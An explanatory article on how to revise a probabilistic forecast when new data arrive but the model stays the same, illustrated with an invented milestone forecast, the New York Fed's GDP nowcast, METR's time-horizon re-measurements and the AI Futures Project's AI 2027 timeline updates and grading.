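# Revising a forecast after new data when the model stays the same

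## What a forecasting model contains and what it reports

Some forecasting models take assumptions about how far off an event is and how fast the world is moving towards it, and give a range of possible dates with a probability for each. Forecasters tend to keep such a model for years, during which new data often show that progress is slower or faster than they expected. They then have to change the forecast even though the model stays the same. Statisticians, insurers, project managers, economists and climate scientists face some version of this problem.

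Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast for a technical milestone in January 2025. On her scale, the milestone is 6 units of progress away. She expects about 1 unit a year and gives the milestone an even chance of happening by January 2031. Two years later, progress has been slower than 1 unit a year, but nobody has found a mistake in her equations. To revise the date, she could add only the months lost to the slow start, or she could assume that the slow pace will continue until the milestone, which may add years. Both revisions use the same data and equations, but they differ in how much she thinks she can learn about the long-run pace from two years of data.

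Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, after he left the company in 2024. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (2025), a dated scenario of AI progress. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, summarised the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: AI agents that write software become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research itself, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The group's second forecast, set out that December in *AI Futures Model* (2025), is a simulation model that gives probabilities for the dates of several milestones. Automated Coder (AC) is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers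 working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

*AI 2027* follows a single forecast path, while the AI Futures Model computes thousands and so can give a probability for each date. The scenario's path is a dated series of intermediate values that anyone can compare with real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The path never represented the group's average expectation. Eli Lifland, who worked on both forecasts, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication the median had moved later, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

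### The layers of a forecast

A forecast of this kind has five layers: structure, parameter distributions, input data, the output distribution, and whatever the forecaster adds on top.

A model's structure is its set of equations and causal links. The invented forecaster has one equation, in which the years to arrival equal the distance divided by the pace. The AI Futures Model has many equations, which combine the computing power and human labour that go into AI research with the work that AI takes over, and convert the total into better software. The model then computes when AI can do all of a company's coding, when it can match the best human researcher at choosing experiments, and how quickly it improves itself after that. A different structure can produce different dates from the same measurements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the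 length of task (in human working time) that a system completes at a set success rate. METR has extrapolated the time horizon by assuming steady exponential growth over calendar time. The AI Futures Project starts from the same measurements but lets growth depend on computing power, labour and automation.

Parameters are the quantities that the equations need, such as a growth rate. A forecaster who is unsure of one enters a distribution instead of a single number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, against 8 in the alternative it proposes. METR also objects that one of the 33, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move AC from 2028 to 2049. In a milder version of this check, Kokotajlo replaced accelerating growth with a plain exponential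 in his own settings, and AC came five years later, in 2034. The choice of distribution for one uncertain parameter can therefore matter more than most of the equations. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Input data are the measured or projected series that go into the equations. The invented forecaster has only a starting date and a distance of 6 units, which she takes as known. The AI Futures Model uses projections of the leading company's computing power and workforce. Such projections can become outdated. When the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in August 2026, one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, noted that these series dated from the previous December and that he now expected more capital spending on AI. The invented forecaster compares measurements of progress itself, such as the units covered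 since January 2025, with what the model led her to expect, rather than using them as inputs.

The output distribution is the set of probabilities the computer returns, one for every date. Most forecasters then adjust it for whatever the model leaves out, sometimes by a lot, and what they believe afterward is their all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for AC from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He moved the date by which AC has a 90% chance of arriving from 2062 to 2085. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that his median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged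 and widened the distribution on both sides. A reader given such a group's "forecast" needs to know whether it is the model's output or a person's adjusted view.

An "unchanged model" keeps its structure and original parameter distributions. Its output can change, and new figures can go into the input series if they measure the same quantities. The forecaster's adjustment to the output is not part of the model, and she has to reconsider it at each revision because new data may already reflect what she was adjusting for. In August 2026, for example, Halstead suspected that AI systems' poor judgement and misalignment would delay coding automation. But he saw that these faults had already reduced the measured speed-up of programmers, so subtracting for them in full would have counted them twice.

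### Median date, modal year and probability by a date

A forecaster can work out the output distribution by hand if the model has one equation and one uncertain parameter, but with 33 parameters she has to simulate it. In each simulation run, which represents one possible future, the computer draws a random value for every parameter, follows the equations forward and records when the milestone arrives. It repeats this many times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, for instance, summarises 10,000 samples of the parameter values of another AI forecasting model.

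Three figures do most of the reporting:

- The median date is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Half the runs arrive before it.
- The modal year is the single calendar year with the highest probability of containing the event.
- The probability by a date is the chance that the event has happened before a stated date, or the share of runs that have arrived by then.

The median date and the probability by a given date come from the same curve, so they should agree, but people's estimates of them do not always match. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose answers differed hugely depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability or given a probability and asked for a year.

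The invented forecast has simple enough numbers to show all three. Its one uncertain parameter is the long-run pace, meaning the average over the whole distance. The pace has a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a normal distribution (the ordinary bell curve). It is therefore as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it, and it can never be negative. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses a lognormal for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a human judge needs to tell a machine's writing from a person's, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000. The median is about 21,000, which is roughly 10.5 times the lower end, and the upper end is roughly 10.5 times the median. A normal distribution with the same interval would have a median of 112,000.

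The forecaster's estimate of the long-run pace has a median of 1 unit a year and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Moving up one standard deviation multiplies the pace by *e*^0.5, about 1.65, and moving down one divides it by the same number. She therefore sees a roughly two-in-three chance that the long-run pace is between 0.61 and 1.65 units a year.

Write *V* for the pace and *T* for the years from January 2025 to arrival. Then *T* = 6/*V*, and taking logarithms gives

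ln *T* = ln 6 − ln *V*.

Since ln *V* is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, ln *T* is normal with mean ln 6, about 1.792, and the same standard deviation. The arrival time is therefore lognormal too. Its median is 6 years, which is January 2031. For any other date,

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln 6) / 0.5),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*. January 2030 is 5 years out, which gives Φ(−0.365), or 35.8%. January 2029 is 4 years out and gives Φ(−0.811), or 20.9%. The difference, 14.9%, is the chance that the milestone arrives during 2029. Repeating the subtraction for other years gives the whole forecast.

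| Calendar year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| 2028 | 12.6% | 20.9% |
| 2029 | 14.9% | 35.8% |
| 2030 | 14.2% | 50.0% |
| 2031 | 12.1% | 62.1% |
| 2032 | 9.6% | 71.7% |
| 2033 | 7.4% | 79.1% |
| 2034 | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| After 2034 | 15.3% | |

The modal year is 2029, at about 15%, and the probability of arrival before January 2030 is about 36%. In a simulation of 10,000 runs, the milestone would arrive before January 2030 in about 3,600 runs, including about 1,500 in which it arrives in 2029. The modal year falls before the median date because the distribution has a long tail of late arrivals. Although 2029 is the most likely year, the milestone has about an 85% chance of arriving in some other year.

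Confusing these figures can make a forecast look revised when it wasn't. Someone who noted this forecaster's modal year in 2025 and later saw her median would wrongly conclude that she had moved the milestone from 2029 to 2031. Something similar happened to the AI Futures Project. The year 2027 in the scenario's title was the authors' modal year, and Kokotajlo's median at publication was already 2028. When the new model came out, the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers had compared the old modal year with a different statistic, the new model's arrival date with every parameter at its median. That date comes from a single run. In the invented example it matches the median date, because 6 units at 1 unit a year take 6 years, but in a model with many interacting parameters it can be far from the median of all the runs. Some of the papers also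 took the website's default display for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters. The forecasts had moved later, but these comparisons could not measure by how much.

### Why the forecast moves when the model does not

A card drawn from a shuffled pack has a one in four chance of being a heart. If we learn that the card is red, the chance rises to one in two, although the pack hasn't changed. A forecast from a probabilistic model can change in the same way. The model covers many possible futures, including those in which the first two years go slowly. If those years do go slowly, the forecaster revises the forecast to what the model already implied for that case. Statisticians call this conditioning on the data. It is part of using the model, whereas changing the equations changes the model itself.

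Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Let θ stand for the parameter values and D for the new data:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D).

The vertical bar means "given". P(θ) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gave to those parameter values before the data came in. P(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if those values were the true ones. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values, weighted by the prior, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result, P(θ | D), is the posterior. Each set of parameter values becomes more or less probable according to how well it would have predicted the data. Running the unchanged equations with the posterior in place of the prior gives the revised dates.

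Forecasters often hold likelihoods as rough expectations without writing numbers down. In December 2025 Kokotajlo listed what would change his forecast over the coming year. He would count AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and revenue only doubling or doing worse as evidence for later ones. It also helps to check P(D), because a very small value means that the data were improbable under the model as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, considered an estimate that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, less than three months old, had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. They still kept the model and its parameter distributions for one of their new forecasts and conditioned on the estimate.

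Suppose that in January 2027 the invented forecaster has learned only that the milestone has not yet arrived. She had given arrival in 2025 or 2026 a probability of 1.4%. She now rules that out and scales the remaining 98.6% up to 100%. Her probability of arrival before January 2030 falls from 35.8% to (35.8 − 1.4) / 98.6, or 34.9%, and her median date moves 19 days later. Her forecast has changed while her model has stayed the same, but the change is too small to satisfy the reader who wrote in.

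She learns far more from the distance covered in those two years, because it is direct evidence about the pace. To use it, she needs a likelihood, such as the probability of covering so little distance in two years if the long-run pace were 1 unit a year. Her equation for the arrival time does not include that probability, which depends on how much the pace over two years usually differs from the long-run average and how accurately anyone can measure a unit of progress. If she did not decide on those two things in January 2025, she has to do so now, and the new date will depend heavily on what she decides.

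## Finding out what has changed: the data, the parameters or the model

Before the invented forecaster decides how far two slow years should move her date, she needs to be sure that the years were slow. Her count of the units covered could differ from what she expected because progress was slow or because she now counts units differently. She may also have changed a parameter. A revision should therefore begin with a record that gives a cause for each part of the change from the old forecast to the new one. Most changes have one of five causes.

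| Cause | Example from the invented forecast |
|---|---|
| New observation | She measures the units covered since January 2025. |
| Corrected observation | She recounts and finds that the milestone was 5 units away in January 2025, not 6. |
| Revised parameter judgement | A colleague persuades her that the long-run pace is lower. |
| Changed structure | She adds an equation in which the pace rises near the milestone. |
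| Changed adjustment | She adds six months to the model's date for delays it leaves out. |

The estimated pace can change because of new data or because of the forecaster's judgement. If she applies Bayes' rule to the units covered, the change belongs under new observations. If she enters a different distribution because a colleague has persuaded her to, the change belongs under judgement, and she is no longer using the model's original parameter distributions.

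Without such a record, readers tend to assume that the world has changed. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved about three to five years later. The group attributed this mainly to better modelling and less to new evidence. Someone who saw only the two dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed sharply.

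### How economists account for a revision

Economists who track gross domestic product (GDP) keep records of this kind every week. The first official estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, economists rely on a "nowcast", an estimate based on figures that appear sooner, such as payrolls, retail sales and business surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the American central bank, has published one since 2016, with a break from 2021 to 2023. Its model assumes that a few unobserved factors drive more than 30 published series. Because the factors link the series, the model can forecast each figure before its release.

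Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets*, worked out how the surprise in a release relates to the revision that follows. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, call the surprise "news" and write the revision as a weighted sum:

new nowcast − old nowcast = Σ *w*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the released value of series *j*, *x̂*ⱼ is the model's forecast of it just before the release, and *w*ⱼ is the model's weight on a surprise in that series. The formula covers only new figures. Revisions to old figures need a separate entry.

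The New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016) gives an example. The model forecast 184,600 new jobs for March 2016, and the official figure was 215,000, so the news was 30,400 jobs. The weight was 0.000098 percentage points per thousand jobs, so the release raised the nowcast of GDP growth by 30.4 × 0.000098, or about 0.003 percentage points. The other 184,600 jobs had no effect because the nowcast already included them.

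The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) gives a full record of the week to 24 May 2019, when the nowcast for the second quarter fell from 1.79% to 1.41%.

| Release (April figures) | Forecast | Actual | Weight | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New home sales | −2.39% | −6.92% | 0.009 | −0.043 |
| Durable goods, new orders | −0.49% | −2.11% | 0.019 | −0.031 |
| Durable goods, shipments | +0.36% | −1.56% | 0.117 | −0.226 |
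| Manufacturers' unfilled orders | +0.32% | −0.06% | −0.020 | +0.008 |
| Durable goods, inventories | +0.30% | +0.44% | −0.219 | −0.030 |
| Revisions to older data | | | | −0.057 |
| Total | | | | −0.379 |

More than half of the fall came from the shipments series. About 15% came from corrections to previously published figures. The biggest surprise was in the sales figures, but they had much less effect than shipments because they carried a small weight.

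A series can also grow and still lower the nowcast. Disposable income rose by 0.04% in February 2019, but the model had forecast 0.23%, so the release lowered the nowcast by 0.001 points. Likewise, a record-breaking AI system is no reason to move the forecast date of a milestone earlier if the model had already forecast a record of that size by then.

A series' weight depends on when it is released as well as on how closely it follows GDP. Bańbura and colleagues report that surveys matter most early in a quarter, before firmer figures arrive. In the New York Fed's record, a survey of manufacturers released one month into the second quarter of 2019 had a weight of 0.083 per point of surprise in the nowcast for that quarter. The same survey had a weight of 0.017 in the nowcast for the first quarter when it came out on 1 April, just after that quarter had ended.

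The effects of closely related series are harder to separate. In mid-May 2019, surprises in industrial production and in capacity utilisation (the share of factory capacity in use) together took 0.55 points off the nowcast. The two series contain much the same information, so their combined effect is informative but the division between them means little. Because of this overlap, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues later removed capacity utilisation from the model (*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, 2023).

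The New York Fed also re-estimates the model's parameters and reports the effect on a separate line. Almuzara and colleagues ran their rebuilt model on the data that had been available in past years and added up the nowcast's movements by cause. Parameter revisions, which here include changes to the model's allowances for extreme values, made up 6.3% of the movement in 2017–2019 and 19.0% in 2021–2022. The share from revisions to old data fell from 9.4% to 4.8%.

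New parameters can change a forecast substantially when conditions are unusual. In the reconstruction for the third quarter of 2020, the nowcast was 51% annualised growth on 2 July, and re-estimating the parameters that month lowered it to 27%. Without a separate line showing the effect of the parameters, a reader would have looked for very bad economic news in early July to explain the drop.

A milestone forecaster can copy most of this. At each revision she writes down the values her model implies for the next few observations, and at the following revision she compares them with what happened. She will rarely have estimated weights, but she can run the model with and without each new figure and note how far the forecast date moves.

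### Why the split depends on the order

Running the model with and without each change creates a problem that doesn't arise with the nowcast's weighted sum. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the invented forecaster makes two changes at once. Her recount puts the milestone 5 units away in January 2025 instead of 6, and she lowers her central estimate of the long-run pace from 1 unit a year to 0.8. Her central arrival time goes from 6/1 = 6 years to 5/0.8 = 6.25 years, so her median moves from January to April 2031.

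The three months are the net result of two much larger effects, and the size of each depends on which change she makes first.

| Order | Effect of distance (years) | Effect of pace (years) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance first | −1.00 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Pace first | −1.25 | +1.50 | +0.25 |
| Average of the two | −1.125 | +1.375 | +0.25 |

At the slower pace, each unit takes 1.25 years instead of 1. That adds 1.5 years over 6 units but 1.25 years over 5. Likewise, removing a unit saves 1 year at the old pace and 1.25 years at the new one. A quarter of a year therefore comes from the two changes together, and she counts it as part of whichever change she makes second. Averaging the results from the two orders splits it equally between the changes.

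Economists call this average over all possible orders the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. It treats every cause alike, but the number of model runs it needs doubles with each added cause. Five causes can be ordered in 120 ways, which takes 32 runs, one for each combination of old and new settings.

Because the equation is so simple, she could also report each change as a ratio. The shorter distance multiplies the arrival time by 5/6 and the slower pace multiplies it by 1.25, regardless of which change she applies first. This doesn't work for a model in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

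If a forecaster measures the causes of a revision in only one order, it makes sense to start with corrections to old data, because the surprise in a new figure is its difference from the model's forecast, and that forecast should be based on the corrected series. New observations come next, followed by judgements about parameters, changes to the model's structure and finally any adjustment added to the model's forecast. She should use the same order at every revision and publish it. Otherwise she could make any cause look somewhat larger or smaller by moving it in the sequence.

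### New measurements of old AI systems

When a forecast depends on one closely watched series, corrections to the data are easy to mistake for progress. METR's time horizon is such a series in AI forecasting. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks behind it from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and altered 53 others (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, then remeasured 14 AI systems. The table gives the task length at which some of these systems succeed half the time.

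| AI system | Old measure (minutes) | New measure (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The systems were the same, but the older ones now scored lower and the newer ones higher, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old measure and 61 times on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall, and it may well be right. But the 34-day drop comes from the change in the measure, and a forecaster would be wrong to record it as new progress.

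Comparing different periods adds to the confusion. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* said the most relevant news in the release was much faster estimates of AI progress, and it contrasted them with METR's old doubling time of seven months. That older figure, 196 days, covers the years from 2019, and it hardly changed when METR combined the new measurements with the old ones for the earliest systems. For the period since 2024 alone, the doubling time was already 109 days on the old tasks, and it fell to 89 with the new tasks. So 87 of the 107 days between 196 and 89 come from looking at a later period, and 20 come from measuring differently. The faster growth since 2024 is real evidence, but most of it was visible before the new tasks existed.

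METR's checks on the new software also show, in real data, that the effect attributed to each change depends on which change comes first. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. If the software changes first, it subtracts 16 minutes and the tasks add 41. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. Some of this is random variation between test runs, but a record that used only one order would show either a noticeable negative effect from the software or almost none.

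A second re-measurement followed within weeks. METR fits a curve to each system's results, in which the chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* grows:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

The horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β controls how steeply the curve falls. METR (2026) explained in March that its calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow. The strongest systems succeed on most of the tasks, so their curves cross 50% near the end of the task set, where there are few results to constrain them. A curve that is too shallow there falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. Weak systems' horizons came out too short, so the mistake also exaggerated the growth from weak systems to strong ones.

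According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its estimates on 3 March. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, from around 14.5 hours, as reported by Blockchain News, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Estimates for other recent systems fell by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 17% cut equals about a month of progress, so a forecaster who compared the February figure with a corrected figure for a later system would understate the growth between them by that much.

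The effect of the correction also depends on which success rate the forecaster uses. The penalty had generally lowered the 80% horizons, so removing it raised them, but the 50% horizons of the newest systems fell. The AI Futures Model defines its requirement for AC at 80% success. The same correction could therefore make AI systems seem less capable to someone watching the 50% chart and slightly more capable to someone using that model.

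The changes from both re-measurements are small compared with the uncertainty in any single estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 in February ran from 6 to 98 hours, which is about four doublings, or 16 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR calculated that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the system's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. It also found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point toward longer tasks, so a better performance can produce a lower estimate. In a METR note (2026), a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

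These problems are manageable if the forecaster keeps the old measurements when new ones arrive. She can then rerun her previous forecast on the corrected series, without new systems, and record the difference as a correction. If the new measure covers only some of the old systems, she should compare the two trends on the systems that both include. METR's comparison since 2023 doesn't quite do this, because its two sets of systems overlap but aren't identical.

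### The AI Futures Project's update of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four main reasons why Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

| Reason given | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Switch to METR's new version of the time horizon | Corrected observations |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New observations |
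| Present doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland) | Parameter judgement, based partly on both kinds of data |
| Time horizon required for AC cut from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo) | Parameter judgement |

The first two reasons in the table affected the forecast at least partly through the third, the shorter doubling time. The group attributes that change to the faster trend in METR's new version, to the new systems staying on the fast trend since 2024, and to its own further analysis of existing data. The data did not determine the exact doubling time, since two forecasters with the same measurements chose 4 and 4.5 months.

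The re-measurement may account for much of the cut. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (5.4 months) to 131 days (4.3 months), about as far as Kokotajlo and Lifland cut theirs. The match is only suggestive, because Kokotajlo and Lifland do not say which period they used. The new systems also gave them separate grounds for expecting fast growth to continue. But if their old figure of 5.5 months came from a measure that understated growth, part of the April shift corrects an earlier forecast and doesn't reflect anything AI companies did in early 2026.

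The cut in the AC requirement is harder to check because Kokotajlo attributes it to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6, and there was no forecast of that to compare it with. Opus 4.6 is also among the new time-horizon results, so the same system moved his date earlier in two ways. That is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its time horizon implied, because it would then be evidence about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. But if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted them twice.

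The update contains no breakdown of the roughly 18-month shift in Kokotajlo's median, but a rough calculation can compare his two parameter changes. It assumes that horizons grow at a constant exponential rate and that a working year has 2,000 hours. METR's corrected results put Opus 4.6's 80% success horizon at about 70 minutes. Reaching 3 years from there takes 12.3 doublings, and reaching 1 year takes 10.7.

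The wait is 12.3 × 5.5, or about 68 months, with the old values and 10.7 × 4, or about 43 months, with the new ones. Of the 25 months saved, the shorter doubling time accounts for between 16 and 18 and the lower requirement for between 6 and 9, depending on which change is applied first. Growth can accelerate in the AI Futures Model, so its dates and total shift differ from these, and the calculation suggests only that the doubling time mattered more than the requirement.

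Readers can improve on this by entering their own parameter values on the model's public website. They could change the doubling time and the requirement one at a time, in both orders, to see how far each change moves the date. The result would apply only to Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland's median moved at least as far, although he cut the doubling time by less and the group mentions no change to his requirement.

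Some other evidence in the update has no clear place in such a record. The group mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, that events were running at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gives the researchers' views a little weight but does not tie them to a parameter, so they may have influenced a parameter choice or the adjustment on top of the model. The update also does not separate the adjustment from the model's output. Lifland's adjusted median in December was mid-2032, but the April comparison starts from early 2032.

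Rerunning the model cannot separate the effect of METR's new tasks from that of the newly tested systems, because each forecaster combined both in a single doubling time. To separate them, Kokotajlo and Lifland would each have had to write down a doubling time based on METR's new version before adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and another after adding them.

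## Measuring actual progress against the forecast path

The invented forecaster's path is a straight line that starts at zero in January 2025 and gains 1 unit a year, reaching 2 units in January 2027. Suppose she measures 1.3 units by then, on the same scale she used at the start. She can express the shortfall as a pace multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the forecast speed. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as forecast.

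### Two formulas for the pace

One formula compares gains at the same date:

gain ratio = (actual value − starting value) / (path value − starting value).

In January 2027 this gives 1.3/2, or 0.65. The other formula compares the time taken to get to the same value:

time ratio = time the path took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it.

The forecast path reached 1.3 units after 1.3 years, in April 2026. Actual progress took 2 years to reach the same point, so the time ratio is also 0.65. The formulas agree because the path is straight. If it gains *a* units a year, it takes *x*/*a* years to gain *x* units. If actual progress takes *t* years to gain the same *x* units, both ratios equal *x*/(*at*).

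The time ratio and the gain ratio differ on a curved path. Suppose her path started slowly and accelerated, with *t*²/6 units after *t* years. It would still reach 6 units in six years, but only 0.67 in the first two. If actual progress follows the same curve at 65% of the speed, after two years it is at 0.28 units, where the forecast path was after 1.3 years. The time ratio is still 0.65, but the gain ratio is 0.42. On an accelerating path, the gain ratio makes slow progress look slower than it is and fast progress look faster. On a path that levels off, it makes both look closer to schedule.

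Revenue, computing power and METR's time horizons tend to grow exponentially, which is an extreme case of acceleration. Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every year on the path. After two years the path is at 400, while reality, moving at 65% of the pace, is at 246. In raw units that is a gain of 146 out of 300, or 0.49. In doublings, it is 1.3 out of 2, or 0.65. Taking logarithms straightens an exponential path, so the two formulas agree again:

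pace = ln(actual / start) / ln(path / start).

The gain ratio is easier to compute because it uses only the path's value at the checkpoint. The time ratio requires knowing the path between its dated values, and beyond the present date if reality is ahead of the forecast. But a forecaster who wants to revise a date needs the time ratio, because only it shows what date on the path matches the progress made so far.

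### Two entries from *AI 2027*

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in Python software. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The actual gain was 2.5 points and the forecast gain was 13, so the gain ratio is 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

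Scores on a test cannot exceed 100%, so the last few points may be harder to gain than the first. Comparing log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentages is a common way to correct for this, but here it lowers the ratio only slightly, to 0.16. Measuring at a later date doesn't change the result much either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%. If the scenario's path rose in a straight line from the beginning of April to the end of June, it passed that score after about two months. The actual best score took up to nine months to reach that level, so the time ratio was at least 0.23.

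The choice of starting value can matter more. Epoch AI also reports a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% on the same test. The best score was 55.0% when the forecast was made and 71.7% after OpenAI's o3 appeared. The actual gain was 78% of the predicted gain when measured from 55.0%, but 56% when measured from 71.7%.

The second entry is OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached it by October. Counted in whole months from April, the rise took two months in the scenario and six in reality, a time ratio of about one third. The ratio is rough because a month is long compared with the interval. It is 0.49 if counted to 30 June and 1 October, and 0.29 if counted to 1 June and 31 October.

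Lifland gave the group's own figure for valuation, 44%, in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. That is within the range for a time ratio, but a ratio of dollar gains can also produce it. The scenario's valuation for April 2026 was $1 trillion, so steady exponential growth from June 2025 would put it at about $758 billion at the end of December, when the grading data ended. OpenAI's gain of $200 billion was 44% of the $458 billion gain on that path. On a log scale, the same comparison gives 55%.

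The 44% therefore does not show which formula the AI Futures Project used for each entry. But when the group later converted a combined pace of 75% into a date, it divided the 1.75 years between April 2025 and January 2027 by 0.75, which treats the multiplier as a time ratio counted from the scenario's publication. If some of the entries in the average are gain ratios on curved paths, the resulting date will be somewhat wrong.

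### The grading of February 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions with data up to the end of 2025. The table shows the main results. The SWE-bench figure is the gain ratio calculated above. The revenue figure follows from Lifland's statement that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.

| Indicator | Scenario's path | Actual | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
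| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 1.16 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the path | | 0.66 or 1.04 |
| Research uplift (how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research) | | | 0.17 |
| Computing power (7 predictions) | | Mostly on pace | |

The largest training run was the possible exception on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model using substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They described their uncertainty as extremely wide because companies reveal so little about their training runs.

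The overall figure of roughly 65% depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories and then averaging the categories gave results between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. A median of 84% means that at least eight of the 15 predictions scored 84% or better, so a minority of large misses pulled the mean down.

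Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they can track capabilities directly, and because they are much less sure what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce than how much computing power companies will have. This is a good reason to use it when revising the date of a capability milestone, but a weaker one when judging the accuracy of the scenario as a whole. The result ranges from 58% to 84% depending on the average, which is a good argument for choosing one before the results are in.

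Averaging multipliers also favours the faster indicators. Valuation at 0.44 and revenue at 1.16 average 0.80. But one month of forecast progress took 2.27 months for valuation (1/0.44) and 0.86 months for revenue (1/1.16). Those times average 1.57 months, a pace of 0.64. A forecaster who plans to divide by the multiplier to get a date should know which average she has, because averaging times gives the slowest indicators much more weight.

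Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the scenario's text and judged that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. As predicted, AI agents that could order a meal or book a trip appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. The clearest miss was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but which they estimated at two months or less in reality.

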